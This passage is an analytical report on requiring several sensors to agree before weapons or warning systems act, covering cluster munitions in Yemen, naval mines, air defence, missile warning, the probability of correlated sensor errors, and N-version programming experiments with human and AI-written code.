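None of the five conditions requires two sensors to agree or a submunition to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one. The original submunitions in Russia's RBK-500 SPBE bomb, for example, searched with infrared alone, and Jenzen-Jones still counts the series as meeting the single-target condition. The bomb falls under the ban because it holds 15 submunitions. He also works out that if Textron made a skeet heavier than four kilograms, a single canister of four could escape the ban without any change to the sensors.

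The exemption therefore favours weapons with few, heavy submunitions that are unlikely to remain live on the ground. These features limit the damage from each weapon and the danger after the battle, but they don't indicate how well the weapon recognises a tank.

### The CBU-105 in Yemen

Saudi Arabia, which has not joined the convention, bought CBU-105s from the United States, and the coalition it led used them in Yemen from 2015. Human Rights Watch investigated at least five attacks in one report (February 2016) and counted at least six in another (May 2016).

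The worst documented harm came on 12 December 2015 near the port of al-Hayma. Residents of a fishing village 1.5 kilometres away saw about 20 parachutes fall towards the port, then a second group drift towards their homes on the wind. The explosions wounded a woman and two children indoors, and doctors had to amputate the woman's lower right leg. Human Rights Watch notes that these weapons can't detect people. Its evidence doesn't show whether the skeets over the village detected something that matched their profile, such as a warm vehicle, or found nothing and self-destructed. If they self-destructed, they injured the family even though their sensors had worked correctly.

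A Textron spokesman said the weapons were "made to target armored-vehicles" and were not intended to target people. But Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, damaged or intact, at any of the sites it documented. The Saudi military admitted using the weapons once, in April 2015, and said it used them against vehicles. If Human Rights Watch is right, the attackers repeatedly released a weapon designed to find armoured vehicles over places that had none. A confirmation rule can't correct that choice, because any object a skeet engages there is a wrong target.

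The dispute over the CBU-105's reliability is about duds. US export rules allow only cluster munitions that "after arming do not result in more than 1 percent unexploded ordnance", and the US government said the CBU-105 met this standard. Mother Jones' *How US Cluster Bombs Banned by Most Countries Ended Up in Yemen* (2015) reports that it did so in laboratory settings. At a 1 percent dud rate, five bombs with 40 skeets each would leave two duds on average.

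Human Rights Watch found evidence that canisters had landed with skeets still attached in at least three attacks in Yemen. A guard at a fort in Sanhan told researchers that he had seen at least 20 unexploded skeets there. At the claimed failure rate, 50 bombs would be expected to leave 20 duds. A photographer later saw at least 11 canisters at the site, which implies at least two bombs, but nobody has established how many fell. The evidence strongly suggests that the weapon performed worse than claimed, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate from it because they learn about duds only when people find them and have no count of the skeets that worked.

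Both sides could also be partly right because of the words "after arming." Jenzen-Jones says a skeet can't arm unless its canister has released it properly. Skeets that hit the ground still attached may therefore not count against the 1 percent, even though the weapon failed. Human Rights Watch, which chairs the US campaign against cluster munitions, counts them as failures.

Even if the 99 percent figure were true, it would not measure how well a skeet recognizes targets. A skeet that mistakes a bus for a tank and explodes over it counts as a success because it leaves no dud.

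### Mines that wait for several signals

Naval mines have combined sensors since the Second World War. A passing ship disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, makes engine and propeller noise, and lowers the water pressure beneath it. A *multi-influence mine* measures two or three of these effects and explodes only if they occur together in the expected pattern. Otherwise it stays armed on the seabed.

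Navies adopted mines that combine magnetic, acoustic and pressure sensors mainly to defeat minesweepers, which tow equipment that imitates a ship's magnetism or noise. A mine that also requires a pressure change is much harder to fool, because only something close to a real ship can produce one. Requiring the sensors to agree is therefore a good way to distinguish ships from imitations, but it doesn't distinguish warships from container ships, which produce all three signals too. In 1945 American aircraft laid thousands of mines around Japan, including some that combined pressure with magnetism. They were very hard to sweep and sank a great many merchant ships, as intended, but they would also have sunk a neutral freighter that triggered the same sensors.

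Some mines also count ships and explode only when a set number have passed. Unlike the repeat look described earlier, this delay provides no further evidence about the ship the mine eventually sinks. The cluster-munitions treaty does not cover mines.

### Aircraft and small drones

Air-defence crews identify an aircraft from its speed, its flight path and its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe). A jet that flies fast towards a ship, is outside any civilian air route and does not reply appears suspicious on all three counts. But the speed and flight path both come from the radar, so both will be wrong if the radar has mixed up two aircraft. The third sign is a missing reply, which is weak evidence, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Three sources may therefore seem to agree when the crew has only one radar track and a missing reply.

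When the signs conflict, the aircraft is usually labelled "unknown". The crew can then keep it in a reversible hold or send a fighter to look. Some systems can act without waiting for a crew to resolve the conflict. Phalanx, a gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, can detect, track and engage them in automatic mode without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023.

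Systems against small drones typically combine a radar, a radio receiver and a camera. The radar finds a small moving object, which may be a bird. The receiver listens for signals between a drone and its pilot. The camera then turns to the spot so that software or a person can look. In many systems the radar and receiver only direct the camera, and a person makes the decision, so there may be no fixed rule that the sensors must agree. If one sensor finds nothing, the system can keep tracking or alert the operator.

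A rule requiring all three sensors to agree would miss any drone that flies without a radio link, as the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia apparently did. A two-of-three rule would still catch it if both the radar and the camera detected it. All three sensors could also agree on a hobbyist's drone, because they don't detect whether a drone is attacking.

Outsiders can say little about how well these systems perform. Watts, who helped compile a catalogue of air-defence systems, relied on press releases, marketing material, reports by non-governmental organisations and news coverage. He warns that such sources can't establish what role an operator really plays in authorising a strike. They can't establish how many sensors must agree either, since a brochure that lists a radar and a camera rarely gives the rule for combining them.

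### Two kinds of evidence for a nuclear attack

The United States applies a principle called *dual phenomenology* to warnings of a missile attack. Two systems that rely on different physical effects should both detect the missiles before leaders treat the warning as reliable. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars in places such as Greenland and Alaska use radio waves to detect the missiles or warheads once they have risen above the horizon.

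Satellites and radars have different weaknesses. Sunlight on clouds might look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but it returns no radar echo. A computer fault at a radar station creates no heat over a missile field for a satellite to detect. Staff compare the reports, and if only one system indicates an attack, they look for a fault and wait for more data. The rule governs how people assess a warning but does not block a launch, so a president could still act on a single source.

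Agreement takes time, because the radars can't detect a missile as early as the satellites can. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the satellites report two minutes after launch and the radars report after twelve. Waiting for both would leave less than 18 minutes before impact, instead of less than 28.

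Some planners hope AI could recover part of this time by analysing the satellite data faster. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because staff would have to check the AI's output, which could use up the minutes saved. The AI analysis also wouldn't count as a second phenomenon, since it would start from the same infrared data.

Satellites and radars regularly detect real launches during missile tests. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at the United States, so the only real trials of the whole procedure have been false alarms. Even when satellites and radars agree, they confirm only that missiles are flying and roughly where they are going, not what the warheads contain or whether the launch was a mistake.

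### Signs that a weapon's sensors could read

The rules so far all combine evidence that something is a target, but evidence that it is protected could also stop a shot. The latest Russian SPBE submunitions can reportedly work with an IFF system to avoid hitting friendly vehicles. Hospitals and ambulances display the red cross, but radar and laser scanners can't detect it because it is paint or cloth. Hinck and colleagues show a photograph of two British armoured vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, that look nearly identical apart from small emblems. A munition that checked only heat and shape would probably confirm both as targets.

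One proposal is an emblem that several sensor types can read. A hospital would send out a radar signal with its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon would look up both in a database, then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. When the tag replied, the weapon would break off the attack. Depending on distance, the exchange might begin up to 30 seconds before impact, which could also give people inside a little time to leave.

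The scheme uses several checks to stop an army from hiding a tank behind a fake hospital signal. A weapon that needs two sensors to agree before it fires will hold fire if one breaks, but under this scheme the weapon stops only if every check succeeds, so a jammed database link or a power cut at the hospital could let the attack continue. Hinck and colleagues recognise that a missing signal is a problem and suggest referring unclear cases to a person, which requires a working link and enough time. The weapon could instead break off when it receives any one of the signals, but then a single forged signal would protect a tank.

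People are harder to mark than buildings. One idea in the proposal is to put an electronic tag on every portable weapon and treat anyone without a tag as protected, so civilians would need no equipment. But every manufacturer would have to take part, armies would have to refit all existing weapons, and a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag. For the wounded and those who surrender, the proposal relies on cameras, infrared sensors and software trained to recognise posture, which brings back the recognition errors the emblem was supposed to avoid.

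## How far do errors fall when sensors must agree?

Requiring two sensors to agree can cut false alarms a hundredfold if they make their mistakes independently, though more attackers then get through. Most of the benefit disappears if the sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows the size of both effects. The warship's radar, infrared camera and radio receiver each have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 95 percent. Real sensors would have different rates, but equal rates simplify the arithmetic. For now the sensors err independently, so a false alarm on the radar doesn't make one on the camera more likely.

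### Counting the sensors that agree

Probabilities of independent events multiply. If the radar and the camera work independently and each raises a false alarm for 1 harmless aircraft in 100, both will raise one for 1 in 10,000. If each detects 95 percent of attackers, both will detect 90.25 percent.

Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that exactly two sensors raise a false alarm is 3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, because any of the three could be the one that does not. Adding the one-in-a-million chance that all three are wrong gives a total false-alarm probability of 0.0298 percent. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives the general formula, which adds up such terms for any number of identical sensors.

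| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Attackers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 95% | 50 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 90.25% | 98 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 85.7% | 143 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 99.3% | 7 |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 99.75% | 3 |

Compared with using one sensor, requiring two to agree before firing nearly doubles the number of missed attackers, and requiring three to agree lets about one attacker in seven through. Firing when either of two sensors reports a threat stops almost every attacker but doubles the false alarms.

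Requiring two of three sensors to agree misses fewer attackers and flags fewer airliners than relying on one sensor, because it takes two sensor errors to produce a wrong result. But it raises three times as many false alarms as requiring both of two sensors to agree, and it detects no more than that rule against an attacker that keeps radio silence.

Three sensors can beat one on both errors, but two sensors with these settings can't. Thomopoulos and colleagues proved the result about two sensors for any identical pair that passes on only a yes or a no. If a designer uses two sensors and keeps the false-alarm rate at 1 percent, the best rule is to fire when both report a threat and to toss a fair coin when only one does. The false-alarm rate is then 0.01 percent plus half of 1.98 percent, which is 1 percent. The detection rate is 90.25 percent plus half of 9.5 percent, which is 95 percent,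 so the pair does exactly as well as one sensor.

The proof assumes that each sensor's threshold stays fixed, so the result doesn't hold if designers change it. Suppose the readings for attackers and for harmless aircraft follow bell curves of equal width that fit the 1 percent false-alarm rate and 95 percent detection rate. If the designer lowers each threshold until the sensor detects 97.5 percent of attackers, that sensor's false-alarm rate rises to about 2.2 percent. When both sensors must agree, the ship still detects 95 percent of attackers, as it did with one sensor, but raises false alarms for only about 0.05 percent of harmless aircraft. If a manufacturer adds a second sensor without resetting the first, false alarms fall but the ship misses more attackers.

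Counting votes also discards information, because a yes vote doesn't show whether a sensor barely passed its threshold or passed it easily. In an example from Thomopoulos and colleagues, four sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 95 percent. If two of the four must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 1.4 percent and the detection rate rises to 99.95 percent. A computer that combines the raw readings could reach 0.1 and 99.98 percent, assuming it has the right statistical model of every sensor. However, one wildly wrong reading can dominate a sum, while in a vote it counts only once. As a compromise, each sensor can send an extra bit or two showing how confident it is.

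### How often an alarm is right

A commander who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the aircraft is to be an attacker. That depends on the *base rate*, the share of all aircraft that are attackers. Suppose 10,000 aircraft pass the ship and 10 of them are attackers.

| Rule | Attackers flagged | Harmless aircraft flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
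| Both of two | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| All three | 8.6 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 9.9 | 3.0 | 77% |
| Either of two | 10.0 | 198.8 | 5% |

The radar mistakes only 1 in 100 harmless aircraft for a threat, yet about 91 percent of its alarms are false because harmless aircraft far outnumber threats. When at least two of the three sensors must agree, 77 percent of alarms are correct, but that figure averages two very different cases. An alarm is almost certainly correct if all three sensors report a threat, but only about 31 percent likely to be correct if only two do.

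This is easier to calculate with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an aircraft is an attacker are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm is 95 times as likely for an attacker as for a harmless aircraft (95 percent against 1 percent), so it multiplies the odds by 95. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 95 again, giving 9,025 to 999, or about nine to one.

If the 10,000 included 1 attacker instead of 10, the same two alarms would be right only 47 percent of the time. In a battle where half the approaching aircraft are attackers, a single radar alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. A commander therefore can't judge how far to trust an alarm from a test report that gives only the false-alarm and detection rates.

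*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) cites 15 deployments of police face recognition at public events in South Wales. The system led police to 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls this "a false alarm rate of 91.3%", a common use of the term to mean the share of alarms that were wrong. The share of innocent passers-by whom the system flagged was presumably far lower, though calculating it would require knowing how many faces the cameras scanned. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle so many false alarms by having people check each one, but he doubts that an officer facing someone believed to be armed could do the same.

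### Choosing the rule

Engineers study these questions under the name *distributed detection*. According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), much of the early work concerned radar networks. Sending data was expensive, so each station processed its own readings and sent only a short message to a central computer.

Research grew quickly after Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended the standard theory of detection from one sensor to several. They proved that two sensors with independent errors should each report a target when the *likelihood ratio* is above a threshold. This ratio is how much more probable the sensor's reading would be if a target were there than if none were.

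Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* retells an earlier example with two identical sensors and a penalty that rises steeply when both are wrong at once. If the penalty is high enough, the designer should give the identical sensors different thresholds so that they are rarely wrong together. This matters for a weapon that fires only when both sensors agree, because it would shoot at an airliner only if both were wrong.

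*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) gives a rule for combining the sensors' reports, which Tenney and Sandell had not worked out. The rule computes a weighted score. The weights come from each sensor's error rates, so more reliable sensors get larger weights. A "threat" report adds the natural logarithm of the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which for the ship's sensors is log(0.95/0.01), or 4.55. A "no threat" report subtracts the natural logarithm of the rate at which the sensor correctly reports no threat divided by the rate at which it misses an attacker, which is log(0.99/0.05), or 2.99.

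The threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error. If a wrong engagement and a missed threat are equally costly, the threshold for the ship is log(999), or 6.91. Two "threat" reports total 9.11, so the ship fires. One report each way totals 1.57, so it holds. With three sensors, two reports for and one against total 6.12, which still falls short, so all three must agree. The best rule changes when the situation does:

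| Situation | Threshold | Best rule for two sensors | Best rule for three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers in 10,000, errors equally costly | 6.91 | Both | All three |
| 10 attackers in 10,000, a missed threat ten times as costly | 4.60 | Both | Two of three |
| Half are attackers, errors equally costly | 0 | Either | Two of three |

In wartime, the US Navy presumes that approaching aircraft near a carrier are hostile, which follows the same logic as the bottom row. A confirmation rule that suits a peaceful strait can be too strict in a battle, and using a battle rule in a peaceful strait could kill airline passengers.

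Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that, for identical sensors with the same settings, the best rule always requires a fixed number of them to agree. With five sensors, this spares a designer from comparing all 7,581 possible rules under which an extra "threat" report never turns a shot into a hold. They also note that requiring every sensor to agree, or accepting any single one, is a poor choice when there are many sensors. If ten of the ship's sensors all had to agree, the ship would detect only 60 percent of attackers.

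### What a small correlation does

All of these figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice one cause, such as bad weather, can mislead two sensors at once. The *correlation coefficient*, written ρ, measures how strongly their false alarms go together. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both sensors always raise false alarms for the same aircraft. If each sensor has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate at which both are wrong about the same harmless aircraft is:

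p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the joint error rate p² + ρp(1 − p), p² is the rate for independent sensors and ρp(1 − p) is the excess caused by the correlation. With p at 1 percent and ρ at 0.1, the joint rate is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109, or 0.109 percent, about eleven times the rate for independent sensors.

Because false alarms are rare, even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes a joint false alarm much more likely. Once the radar has raised a false alarm, the camera's chance of doing the same is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 10.9 percent, compared with 1 percent if the sensors' errors were independent. The table applies the both-of-two rule to the same 10 attackers among 10,000 aircraft and assumes that detections are as correlated as false alarms.

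| ρ | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 90.25% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 90.3% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 90.7% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 92.6% | 16% |
| 1 | 1% | 95% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.1, most confirmed alarms are false. The detection rate rises slightly because the sensors now tend to miss the same attackers. At a correlation of 1, the second sensor adds nothing.

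The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the sensors' yes-or-no decisions, which usually differs from the correlation between their raw readings. Aalo and Viswanathan (1992) proved in *Asymptotic Performance of a Distributed Detection System in Correlated Gaussian Noise* that for Gaussian noise with a correlation of zero or more, the decisions can't be more strongly correlated than the readings. The gap is large when false alarms are rare. With thresholds set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, readings with a correlation of 0.1 give decisions with a correlation of only about 0.01. For the decisions to have a correlation of 0.1, the readings would need a correlation of about 0.45.

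That is reassuring only if the noise follows a bell curve. A decoy that triggers both sensors at once could cause most of the joint false alarms even if the sensors' ordinary readings are almost uncorrelated.

Gnanapandithan and Natarajan, in *Analysis of the Performance of Decentralized Sensor Network with Correlated Observations*, calculated how much correlated noise raises the error rate when the designer adjusts both the thresholds and the rule to suit it. They assumed a weak signal that was present half the time, and two sensors that each reported one of four levels. The system was wrong 24.8 percent of the time with uncorrelated noise, 28.4 percent at a correlation of 0.5, and 30.5 percent at 0.9. A single sensor with the same signal would be wrong about 30.9 percent of the time, so at 0.9 the second sensor reduced the error rate by only about 0.4 percentage points, even with the best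 settings the search found.

Negative correlation had the opposite effect. At −0.9, the error fell to 7.5 percent, because noise that pushed one sensor towards the wrong answer usually pushed the other towards the right one. For the ship, a negative correlation of only about −0.01 between the decisions would eliminate joint false alarms. Dietterich recommends building AI systems from several different models so that they don't all contain the same critical error. The arithmetic supports this, since a second model trained in the same way on the same images might have a ρ close to 1 with the first.

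### Why more sensors stop helping

A *common-cause failure* is a single event that makes several supposedly independent sensors fail together. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless aircraft, and one in ten of those false alarms has a cause that triggers every sensor on the ship, while the rest arise independently. All the sensors will then raise a false alarm for at least 0.1 percent of harmless aircraft, however many sensors the ship carries.

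| Sensors that must all agree | False-alarm rate, independent errors | False-alarm rate, one in ten shared | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 90.25% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 85.7% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.1% | 60% |

The second sensor still removes almost nine tenths of the false alarms. The third was expected to cut the remainder to a hundredth, but it removes only about 7 percent of it and makes the ship miss about 46 percent more attackers. With ten sensors, about 37 percent of alarms are correct, compared with 46 percent with three, because the added sensors cause the ship to lose more real detections while the shared false alarms remain.

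If each sensor has a false-alarm rate p, and a share s of those false alarms has a cause that triggers every sensor, the system's false-alarm rate can't fall below s × p. A two-of-three rule has the same limit, since a cause that triggers all three sensors also triggers two. A designer can get below this limit only by removing the shared cause or adding a sensor that the cause doesn't affect.

Aalo and Viswanathan found a related limit for a large set of identical sensors detecting a constant signal in noise. If every pair of sensors has the same correlation ρ, the chance of a miss at a fixed false-alarm rate never falls to zero, even with all the raw data from infinitely many sensors. At that limit, the sensors together do only as well as one sensor receiving a signal 1/√ρ times as strong. For a correlation of 0.1, that is about 3.2 times the original signal, equivalent to using ten independent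 sensors.

In their other case, where the correlation fades steadily as the sensors get farther apart, misses do approach zero as the number of sensors grows. Adding a sensor is therefore worthwhile if its errors are largely unrelated to those of the existing sensors. Placing sensors farther apart achieves this for local noise, but it would not help if they all used the same faulty software.

### What is proved and what someone must measure

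Some limits on the both-of-two rule's error rates hold however the sensors' errors are correlated. The sensors can't jointly raise more false alarms than either raises alone, so the ship's false alarm rate is between zero and 1 percent. Each sensor misses 5 percent of attackers, so the rule misses between 5 and 10 percent. These limits are certain if the individual rates are right, but they don't guarantee any reduction in false alarms. The hundredfold reduction can also be proved, but only by assuming that the sensors' false alarms are independent.

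Chair and Varshney's rule also depends on independence. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) adds that the rule is the best possible only for the information that remains after the sensors' data is reduced to yes-or-no decisions. Tsitsiklis warns that independence can be a fairly restrictive assumption, which holds when sensors with unrelated noise look for a known signal but can fail when the signal is unknown. For example, if the ship doesn't know how strongly an attacker reflects radar or gives off heat, a small, cool missile may be hard for both sensors to detect, so their misses will coincide.

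Designing the best system is much harder when the sensors are not independent. Even for two sensors that each send a yes or a no, finding the best settings is "NP-complete", meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Simple thresholds may also no longer be best. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors always receive the same reading, a number from 1 to 4. If one reports whether the number is 1 or 2 and the other whether it is 1 or 3, the central computer can work out the exact number. Two thresholds could not always do this. Sensors that duplicate each other can therefore be more useful if they answer different questions, but merely counting whether their answers agree would then be meaningless.

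If the sensors' settings are fixed, the best way to combine their correlated decisions is known. Drakopoulos and Lee (1991) studied this problem in *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, and a year later Kam, Zhu and Gray gave a general solution in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*. Their solution reduces to Chair and Varshney's rule when all the correlations are zero. Otherwise, it requires the correlations for every pair of sensors, every group of three and so on. The pairs alone are not enough, because if each pair of the ship's sensors has a joint false-alarm rate of 0.109 percent, the rate for all three could be anywhere from zero to 0.109 percent. Ten sensors would require 1,013 correlations for harmless aircraft and another 1,013 for attackers.

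Later researchers tried to work with less information by using *copulas*, functions that combine the separate distributions of several quantities into a joint distribution. Sundaresan, Varshney and Rao, in *Copula-based fusion of correlated decisions*, start from each sensor's own distribution without assuming that the joint one is known. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) extends the idea by choosing among 40 types of copula for each pair of sensors. Researchers still need data to determine which type fits, and ordinary readings may contain hardly any of the joint false alarms that matter most.

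For the ship's both-of-two rule, engineers need to measure each sensor's false-alarm and detection rates and how often the two sensors are wrong about the same object. Even the individual rates are "not readily available in practice", according to *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources*. The paper instead estimates each sensor's errors by comparing that sensor's reports with the system's combined decisions. This can catch a sensor that often disagrees with the others. But if both sensors mistake an airliner for an attacker, the combined decision is also "attacker", so the system would count both reports as correct.

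The base rate has to come from intelligence or traffic records and can change overnight. Designers can avoid needing it by fixing the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and then maximising detection, an approach called the Neyman-Pearson rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid the inputs that Chair and Varshney's rule requires. The commander still needs the base rate to know how many of the alarms are right. Somebody also has to decide how many missed attackers would be as bad as one airliner shot down, which no measurement can settle, and a designer who fixes a maximum false-alarm rate has already made part of that decision.

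## When do different sensors make the same mistake?

Different sensors make the same mistake when something they both depend on fails, or when an enemy deceives them together. A correlation of only 0.1 between two sensors' false alarms makes joint false alarms eleven times as common as they would be if the sensors were independent, so designers need to know what causes it.

### Causes that reach several sensors at once

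Weather is the most familiar shared cause. Suppose that storms cause extra false alarms on both of the warship's main sensors, because rain and wave crests affect the radar and broken cloud affects the infrared camera. One day in ten is stormy, and on those days each sensor raises a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless aircraft. On other days each does so for 0.56 percent, which brings its overall average to about 1 percent. Even if the sensors err independently within each day, both are wrong about 0.028 percent of harmless aircraft overall, nearly three times the 0.01 percent that the averages suggest. On stormy days the rate is 0.25 percent, and a test report that gives only each sensor's average would not show either figure.

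Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, tested seven research systems for vehicles in simulated rain and fog. Each system combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers added the weather to driving data, matching the conditions for both sensors. On average, the systems kept 72 percent of their normal performance in rain but only 29 percent in fog, which degrades both sensors because both rely on light. Terrain can also defeat two sensors at once, since a ridge hides a vehicle from every sensor on the same mast.

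The computer uses a *clock* to work out which readings belong together. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 75 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a late reading puts it in the wrong place. When Gao and colleagues delayed the lidar data by 0.3 seconds, the scores of two tracking systems fell by nearly 60 percent. Turning the lidar by two degrees about one axis reduced the scores of most of the seven systems to zero. Both faults make the sensors disagree, so comparing the sensors can reveal them. But if both sensors take their time from the same faulty clock, their readings still match, and the error appears only when someone compares them with an outside source such as another ship's radar.

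A wrong *position fix* works the same way. The ship's sensors measure each aircraft's direction and distance from the ship, and the computer uses the ship's position to place the aircraft on a map. If jamming shifts that position by 10 kilometres, an airliner in the middle of its air corridor may appear outside it on every display. The radar and the camera have both measured the airliner correctly, but both support the false conclusion that it has left the corridor.

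A failed power supply usually silences sensors, so under a confirmation rule it leads to missed threats. A data link can cause a worse error by making one report look like two. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports a hostile jet to the warship and also to a second ship, which passes the report on. Unless the messages record their original source, the warship may treat the two reports as independent even though both come from one radar.

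*Cueing*, which limits the second sensor to what the first has found, also happens inside software. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, explain that vehicle systems commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar readings that match a proposal. The radar can therefore refine the camera's list but can't add a car that the camera missed.

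*Merged tracks* attach correct evidence about one aircraft to another. A radar beam 1.5 degrees wide is about 1,600 metres across at a distance of 60 kilometres. A fighter and an airliner within that width may produce a single echo, and when they separate, the computer may continue the fighter's track on the airliner. Every sensor that correctly follows the airliner then adds readings to a track labelled as a fighter.

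Shared *training data or labels* can build the same error into two networks that process data from different sensors. Engineers often record a vehicle with radar and infrared simultaneously, and one person then labels both recordings. If that person labels a field ambulance as a troop carrier, both networks learn the mistake. Both may later classify an ambulance as a troop carrier with high confidence, even though they share no code.

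Sensors that share a *target profile* can all confirm the wrong target even when their measurements are accurate. Suppose a profile for missile launchers specifies a long truck with a hot engine and a raised cylinder. A concrete pump truck with its boom up can fit that profile. Lidar measures the length, infrared detects the engine, and radar detects the cylinder. The correlation calculation doesn't cover this case because it only accounts for sensor errors.

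### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers have tested whether using separate teams prevents shared mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without contact, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The claimed reliability comes from multiplying failure probabilities, as it does for a confirmation rule, so it also assumes that failures are independent.

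Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Their program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether they come from a threat that justifies launching an interceptor missile. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a version from the same specification, and every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

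Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99 percent of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them.

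Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary oversights in geometry. The program has to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Because the programs differed, this omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. A vehicle half hidden by trees may likewise lead different sensors to make the same mistake.

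The result angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They called the experiment a small classroom exercise with undisciplined development and too little testing. They also cited their own study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

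*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the number of coincident failures matters more than the number of identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for coincident failures. Their account is partisan, since they quote their critics in order to refute them. But they could cite a NASA-led study that one of those critics had worked on, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

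The dispute was never fully settled. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as debatable, and Lyu had been among the critics. Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on whether separately written programs fail independently. A recent repeat of the experiment helps to answer a different question, whether several versions are still worth having.

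In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 23 models with each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test.

| Result on one million cases | Knight and Leveson, human programmers | Ron and colleagues, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
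| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments. A vote among three human-written programs failed about 18 times less often than a single program. On average, the vote was wrong in 40 cases in a million, compared with about one in a million if the programs had failed independently. These results partly support both sides of the old dispute.

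The AI-written programs were better than the human ones individually but worse when three of them voted. Most of their errors came from one misunderstanding. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. Voting removed the errors that only the worst program made, but not the ones it shared with others. That program failed 10,469 times on its own, while no voting group of three failed more than 419 times.

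Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and Ron and colleagues list that overlap among the factors that could have influenced their results. The study used one specification and one attempt per combination, so the exact numbers could change on a second run.

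### The beta factor

In the earlier example of a common-cause failure, one in ten of each sensor's false alarms had a cause that triggered all the others. Safety engineers call this share *beta*, and the *beta-factor model*, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, uses it to estimate how often duplicates fail together. If one sensor gives a false alarm with probability p, a pair that must agree gives one with a probability of about

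βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first part is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that both sensors fail separately. With p at 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Beta | False-alarm rate when both must agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.020% |
| 5% | 0.059% |
| 10% | 0.108% |

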